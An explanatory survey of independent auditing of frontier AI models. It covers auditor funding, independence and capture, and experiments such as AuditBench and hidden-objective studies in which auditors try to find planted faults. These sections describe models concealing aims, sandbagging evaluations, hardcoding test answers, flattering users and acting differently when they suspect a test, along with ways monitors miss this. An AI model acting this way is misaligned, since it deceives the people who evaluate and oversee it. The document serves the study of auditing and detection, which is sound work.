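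### The industry's version and compliance reviews

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body of leading developers, describes a more modest role for outsiders. It presents outside assessments as support for two internal checks, one of what a model can do and one of whether its safeguards are adequate. It says developers "may engage" assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. This avoids pointless tests, and developers know where their own doubts lie. But an outsider is most valuable where a developer is confident but wrong, and a developer that decides where outsiders look is unlikely to send them there.

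A compliance review is a lighter alternative in which an independent reviewer checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. Aidan Homewood and colleagues proposed such reviews in 2025 and described minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions. In a minimal version, an accounting firm could do much of the work from documents and interviews. If the company in the filter example had promised to test its filter every three months, the reviewer could confirm that it ran the tests but couldn't judge whether the filter worked. As with the audits in Illinois, a company could also pass by promising little. Brundage and colleagues would make that harder by having auditors also apply regulations and industry best practice. A compliance review still suits companies that make precise promises.

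### Who pays the auditor

Financial auditors have had a conflict of interest for more than a century, because the companies they audit usually choose and pay them. Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, had paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. The firm could have lost both sources of income if its auditors had challenged Enron's accounts.

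Congress responded in 2002 by restricting consulting for audit clients and creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and can punish them. In 2023 its inspectors found serious gaps in the evidence behind about 46% of the audits they examined, although they tend to choose risky ones. Investors know much more about bad audits because of these inspections, but good audits are still not routine after two decades of them.

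Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. They would ban fees that depend on the result, stop lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and those companies. They would also limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. In finance the threshold is typically 10% or 15%. With a 15% limit, an AI auditor would need at least seven clients of similar size. Because there are few frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher.

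These rules don't solve the main problem, because an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the client. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding, including insurers, a fund run by regulators, large customers and a levy on the industry, but don't choose between them. Insurers have a strong reason to want accurate estimates of the losses they cover, but much less reason to care about harms they exclude or losses above the policy's limit. A levy would be cheap. If the leading developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, a charge of 0.01% would raise $10 million, enough for several level 2 audits.

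The best evidence for changing who pays auditors comes from pollution control. In a 2013 study by Esther Duflo and colleagues, some factories in the Indian state of Gujarat kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings rechecked. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and those factories then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the change in who paid may not fully explain the improvement. Smoke is also easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. Still, the result is a good reason for an AI regulator to assign some auditors at random and recheck their work.

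In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a single body to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many evaluators are small and can easily become dependent on the companies they assess. Non-cash support can also create dependence. METR says that developers have given it access and tokens (credit for using their models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Evaluators with other work are less vulnerable to this. In the comments on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the research group Redwood writes that losing its official relationships with developers would be disappointing but would not threaten its existence.

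### Grading independence

Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to automate much of their work, and an auditor might use the audited company's own model to do it. Ghanem and Al-Bander rate who controls the auditor on a scale from 0 to 3, and they propose two more scales for audits of AI agents. One measures how far the auditor's AI tools share models, software or safeguards with the system under audit. The other rates the evidence. An audit scores 0 if it relies on the system's own account of what it did, 1 if it relies on logs that the provider could alter, 2 if nobody could alter the records later without leaving traces, and 3 if nobody could have faked them in the first place. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three scores.

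Shared technology matters because similar models make similar mistakes. Suppose the audited model and the auditor's model each miss a fraction p = 0.2 of faults. If their misses are independent, both models miss p² = 4% of faults. If the misses have a correlation ρ of 0.5, both miss p² + ρp(1 − p) = 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. Adding more models from the same family hardly helps, because at that correlation ten of them are equivalent to about 1.8 independent auditors, and adding more can never bring the equivalent above two.

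If a company hired a separate firm and gave it ordinary logs, the audit would score 2 for control and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade could be no higher than 1. If a regulator paid the firm instead and gave it enforceable rights of access, the control score would rise to 3, but the overall grade would stay at 1. That would understate the progress, because an auditor that didn't depend on the company would probably ask harder questions about the same logs. Publishing all three scores would let readers see the improvement and which weakness to fix first.

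### The British plan for an assurance profession

In September 2025, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* aimed to strengthen the market for outside checks on all kinds of AI. It identified problems with quality, skills, access to information and innovation. The government planned to bring together professional bodies and other groups to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for auditors. It also set aside £11 million for new methods. The government's website now labels the plan a publication of the 2024–2026 Starmer government, so it is unclear how much of it will survive.

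The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) also considers whether AI assurance should become a profession. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes certificates at several levels, with specialities such as biosecurity. The think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to accredit evaluators and support them with grants and competitions. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about the qualifications and independence that evaluators need.

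Certificates can keep out incompetent auditors only if examiners know what competent work looks like. Examiners largely know this for network security tests, but not yet for tests of whether a model is hiding its abilities, so certifying auditors too early could give official approval to weak methods. A code of ethics doesn't have this problem, because people already understand what it means to declare a conflict of interest.

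### Embedded evaluators and the risk of capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models and proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies to make a slowdown verifiable. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that Anthropic offered outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes the access as permanent. As described, this access goes well beyond level 1 and has some features of level 3.

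Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects evaluators to make friends at staff drinks and find it harder to criticise them. But he also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, and it is hard to give them that access without risking capture. Brundage and colleagues would reduce the risk with waiting periods, public declarations of interests and, at the higher levels, several teams of auditors. Companies could also rotate evaluators, just as the US nuclear regulator guards against capture by limiting how long its inspectors may stay at one plant.

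Anthropic kept the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not merely unfavourable findings. Chiodo thinks any right to redact defeats the purpose. That goes too far, because publishing a security hole before anyone has fixed it would help attackers. The practical issue is who decides what to redact. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes to arbitration and have the auditor confirm that the public summary is fair.

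Less than a week after Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask companies to:

1. choose evaluators that have no other significant business with them and control what they write
2. embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements
3. allow direct contact with the board and publication after a time-limited redaction process
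4. protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding
5. grant the same access as senior employees who do similar work

Anthropic's offer comes close to meeting the condition on access. The letter allows redactions for reasons that include intellectual property and security, but not legal privilege. The funding condition is probably the hardest to meet while companies pay for their own audits, because a company can decline to renew an auditor's contract.

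### Box-ticking, scarce auditors and unsettled tests

Once companies know what auditors measure, they may raise their scores without improving safety, as the company with the filter did by training it on the test questions. Brundage and colleagues propose fixing the goals of an audit but letting auditors choose and change the tests, and keeping the questions secret from the company. This makes cheating harder, but it also makes audits harder to compare. If one auditor reports that a filter blocks 96% of requests and another reports 92% for a competitor's, the second auditor may have asked harder questions. Using some shared tests alongside the secret ones would help.

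There may also be too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations specialising in frontier AI evaluation employ only a few hundred people. If a level 2 audit takes 15 people four months, it uses five person-years, so 300 people doing nothing else could complete 60 a year, which would be plenty for a handful of companies. The shortage would be more serious at level 3, where auditors stay for years. It would also be more serious in particular specialities if, as Chiodo argues, an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics and combining specialists from several firms under a lead auditor who is responsible for the whole audit.

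The tests are the weakest part of the proposal. Krywko describes an August 2026 study in which the non-profit Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, and Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, says the field doesn't really know how to solve this. Chiodo would sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't expect a test. Steinhardt objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen.

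Brundage and colleagues tell auditors to imitate real use and look for models that underperform on purpose. In January 2026 they thought it would be at least a few months before models could scheme well enough to undermine an audit, and nearly a year has passed since then. Checks that don't depend on a model's cooperation, such as confirming that a filter is switched on, avoid this problem.

Even a well-run audit can examine the wrong thing. The American non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) recommends that auditors match their independence and the breadth of their work to a stated goal, and disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined. The proposal for graded audits meets most of these conditions. In September 2026, the center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* added that a badly designed auditing system could overlook the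 harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public, and cited New York's narrow law on hiring software as a warning.

That criticism applies in part to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its four categories of risk are misuse, unintended behaviour, poor security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They focus on severe harm that auditors can link to a developer's conduct, so an audit might never examine whether a hiring tool built on the developer's model rejects older applicants. Brundage and colleagues reply that audits of developers should work alongside separate checks on particular uses. On that view, a clean report on the developer would not justify an employer skipping its own audit.

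## Experiments on what auditors can find with different access

The higher assurance levels proposed for frontier AI audits cost more partly because they give auditors more access to the model and the company. The extra access is worth paying for only if it helps auditors find faults they would otherwise miss. Researchers can test this by training a model to have a hidden fault and asking auditors to look for it without telling them what it is. The experiments so far show that auditors can find some of these faults. Training data and flexible ways of querying the model help, while looking inside the model helps less often than one might expect.

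### The argument for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because a model can receive far more inputs than anyone can try. An auditor whose queries reveal no fault therefore can't conclude that none exists. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 100,000. An auditor who samples 10,000 conversations at random has about a 10% chance of seeing the fault, while a service with 10 million conversations a day would produce about 100 such answers in that time.

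Auditors are more likely to find failures if they search for them instead of sampling inputs at random, and white-box access speeds up that search. An auditor who has the parameters can calculate which slight change to an input would move the output closer to a failure, make that change, and repeat until the model fails. This works best with images because pixels, unlike words, can be changed slightly. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box searches are competitive for language models, but point out that the two kinds of search tend to find different failures.

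They also think white-box access could provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, an auditor might want to check whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to suit each user's politics. The auditor could pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, but would learn only how the chatbot answers the questions asked. With white-box access, the auditor could train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. This is better evidence than a list of harmless answers, although a better classifier might still succeed.

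Companies worry that deeper access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run white-box tools through an interface that doesn't let them copy the parameters, or work at the company's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues more cautiously that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Queries show how the actual system behaves, work on any kind of model, and are easy for auditors to repeat. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access, which experiments can help settle.

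### A model with a concealed aim

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden aim and had four teams try to discover what it was. The aim exploited a common step in training. In this step, a second model, called a reward model, scores a chatbot's answers, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. If the reward model has a bias, the chatbot can learn to satisfy that bias at the user's expense.

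Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the researchers planted the aim:

1. They added documents about an invented Oxford study to the text the model learned from. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes with chocolate, but others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor.
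2. They trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences when talking to users, and to conceal that it was doing so.

Chocolate in odd recipes is only a symptom of the model exploiting the supposed biases of reward models. An auditor who discovers this exploitation can explain all 47 habits and check whether the model also acts on the other five biases.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the aim. Auditors can therefore sometimes uncover a concealed aim in a model that nobody fully understands. But four results are too few to estimate precisely how often they would succeed. Even if the teams were equally skilled and well equipped, three successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same model, and the researchers had planted its aim. An aim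 that emerged by accident might leave fewer traces, and auditors of a commercial product don't know whether there is anything to find.

Human teams can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced them with AI agents later in 2025. Some of the agents could use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into recurring features, such as one that is active when the text is about chocolate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that these agents succeeded when the researchers had built the autoencoder using the same data as the audited model, but failed when its data did not include the documents about the Oxford study. The autoencoder may therefore have worked partly as a complicated way of searching the training data.

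In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a similar game that tested ten ways to detect models that deliberately do badly on evaluations. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify those models. This result supports Casper and colleagues, though for a fault that is unusually hard to see in a model's answers.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

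AuditBench has far more models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which made 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

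The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small language model. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A second language model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. Each set of tools had 16 attempts at every model, or 896 in all. The overall results for some of the tools were:

| What the auditor could do | Access | Audits that found the behaviour |
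|---|---|---|
| Chat normally | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Also prompt the model in an unusual way | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Also have another model write many varied prompts of that kind | Black-box | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Also read conversations from a separate automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Also alter internal activity to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The unusual prompts included writing the first words of the model's reply and giving the model a plain document to continue. They helped only when another model generated them in bulk, partly because the auditor seldom used them well by itself. In two-thirds of the attempts where the auditor could give the model a document to continue, it never did.

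White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. Among models with the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those that had learned their behaviour from documents, but left it at about 34% for those that had learned from conversations. Among models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by between three and four percentage points.

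Two behaviours help explain this. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Using ordinary chat, the auditor found this bias in one of the models in 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and a tool that answers questions about internal activity raised it to 14, but two of the black-box tools reached 15. The researchers had also used this model while developing their tools, so all of these scores may be too high. Another group of models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the auditor find this behaviour. On models with the weaker training against confession, the auditor found it in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts by having the model write what a user might say. The invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the auditor a lead.

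White-box tools sometimes found good evidence, but the auditor failed to use it. For a model that cheated on programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming. The auditor responded with generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Altering models' internal activity to encourage honesty often made them admit to faults they did not have. A more capable auditor might get much more from the same tools, so the experiment doesn't show that internal access is useless.

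The experiment also doesn't test most of the kinds of access Casper and colleagues had in mind. The auditor could not use the parameters to search for failing inputs, retrain the model or read its training data. The most successful tools were black-box, but they needed more than an ordinary chat window, because public chatbots usually don't let users write the start of a reply. A company that offers auditors only its public product may be withholding a useful form of access that is easy to provide.

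The rates also depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool found it in more than 80% of attempts on models trained on documents, but in about 31% on those trained on conversations. For the hardest combination of training methods, the average across all tools was 22%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two points. Nobody knows which kind of model best resembles one with a naturally occurring fault. All the main results come from versions of a single model, Llama 3.3 70B.

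Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the success rates measure how often auditors miss a fault but not how often they would accuse a harmless model. An audit could also succeed with nine wrong guesses out of ten, so a regulator that acted on every guess would often respond to faults that did not exist.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) extends this kind of test to medicine. The researchers planted biases in clinical language models and had an automated auditor examine 163 of them. It found racial bias most easily, then gender bias, and age bias least easily. Its success with black-box access was closely correlated with how often a model put its bias into words (0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Hospitals should therefore be careful about relying on conversation alone to find biases that affect a model's recommendations but seldom appear in its explanations.

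### Turning internal activity into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the concealed aim and tried a newer white-box tool, the natural language autoencoder. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. One part receives the model's internal activity at a particular word, a long list of numbers h, and describes it in English.
2. The other part reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers, producing an estimate ĥ.
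3. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the average squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖².

If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction gets worse. To score the descriptions, the researchers divide the reconstruction error by the error from always guessing the average activity, then subtract the result from 1. A score of 0 means the descriptions don't help, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Their tools scored 0.6 to 0.8, so a substantial part of the activity was missing from the text.

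This procedure does not require the descriptions to be true, and some contain invented details. For example, the tool's description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that was not in the passage. Broad themes are more reliable than specifics, especially when they recur over several words.

The researchers gave an automated auditor different combinations of tools and access to training data. With the new tool, the auditor could identify the hidden aim without seeing any training data, which it could not reliably do with earlier tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the descriptions and found references to known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The new tool also improved results when the auditor had all the training data.

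But when the auditor had only the text from the first stage of training, a simple search worked well and the new tool added nothing. The auditor often searched for "reward model" and found the invented Oxford study almost immediately. It did worse with the full training data because it tended to look in the later stages, where it expected problems. Training data can therefore be more useful than access to the model's internal workings, provided auditors search the right part. The experiment probably exaggerates this advantage, since a real fault seldom comes with documents that describe it.

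The new tool's success also has caveats. Its developers ran the test, and they applied the tool at a point in the model where earlier research had already found signs of the hidden aim. Tools trained at a later point revealed individual biases but not the connection to reward models, and an auditor looking for an unknown fault would not know where to look. The tool mainly helped the auditor connect odd habits to a common cause, and did little to increase the number of habits the auditor found.

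The best sign that the tool is useful outside these games comes from a fault nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. The symptom was obvious from the outputs, but the researchers needed both white-box access and the training data to trace it to its source.

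### Interpretability in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team originally hoped to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model has proved hard to achieve, but translating internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic uses such tools to monitor deployed models, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

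These decisions weaken the hope that auditors will soon be able to certify a model by examining its internals. Internal access can still be useful, because a tool that is right most of the time can suggest where to look, and auditors can then check that suggestion against the model's behaviour or its training data.

Internal access may also become more valuable as black-box methods get weaker. Auditors and monitoring software often rely on the reasoning that models write before they answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might deteriorate. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill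 and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AuditBench's result in favour of black-box tools may therefore not hold for the newest models, since it comes from an older one.

### How much a clean result is worth

Models often suspect that they are being tested, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, so good behaviour in an audit is weaker evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use. Suppose 10% of models have a serious hidden fault, and an audit finds it in 58% of those models and never flags a model without one. About 4.4% of models with a clean result would still have the fault. If suspicion of testing halved the detection rate to 29%, that figure would be 7.3%, and a clean result would lower the risk by only about a quarter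 instead of more than half.

Nobody knows how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour in audits. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own tools indicated that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. The post fairly criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether this made the models behave better or worse, or by how much. A model may become more careful in a test, which makes the audit too favourable, or it may treat the test as a game and take risks it would otherwise avoid.

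Auditors can't rely on models to say when they are suspicious. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their tool to Claude Opus 4.6 in 16 tests. In 10 of them, it found signs of suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned the suspicion. The tool also missed some suspicion that the model stated openly, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 words or word fragments from each response. Its figures are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model is suspicious.

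One such experiment compared ordinary test questions with versions rewritten to sound like real requests. A chemistry exam question, for example, became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. Across 11 tests, the realistic versions produced as many signs of suspicion as the originals or fewer, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Auditors could run important safety tests in both forms and compare the model's behaviour as well as its suspicion. If it behaves worse in the realistic version, they should put less weight on the original result.
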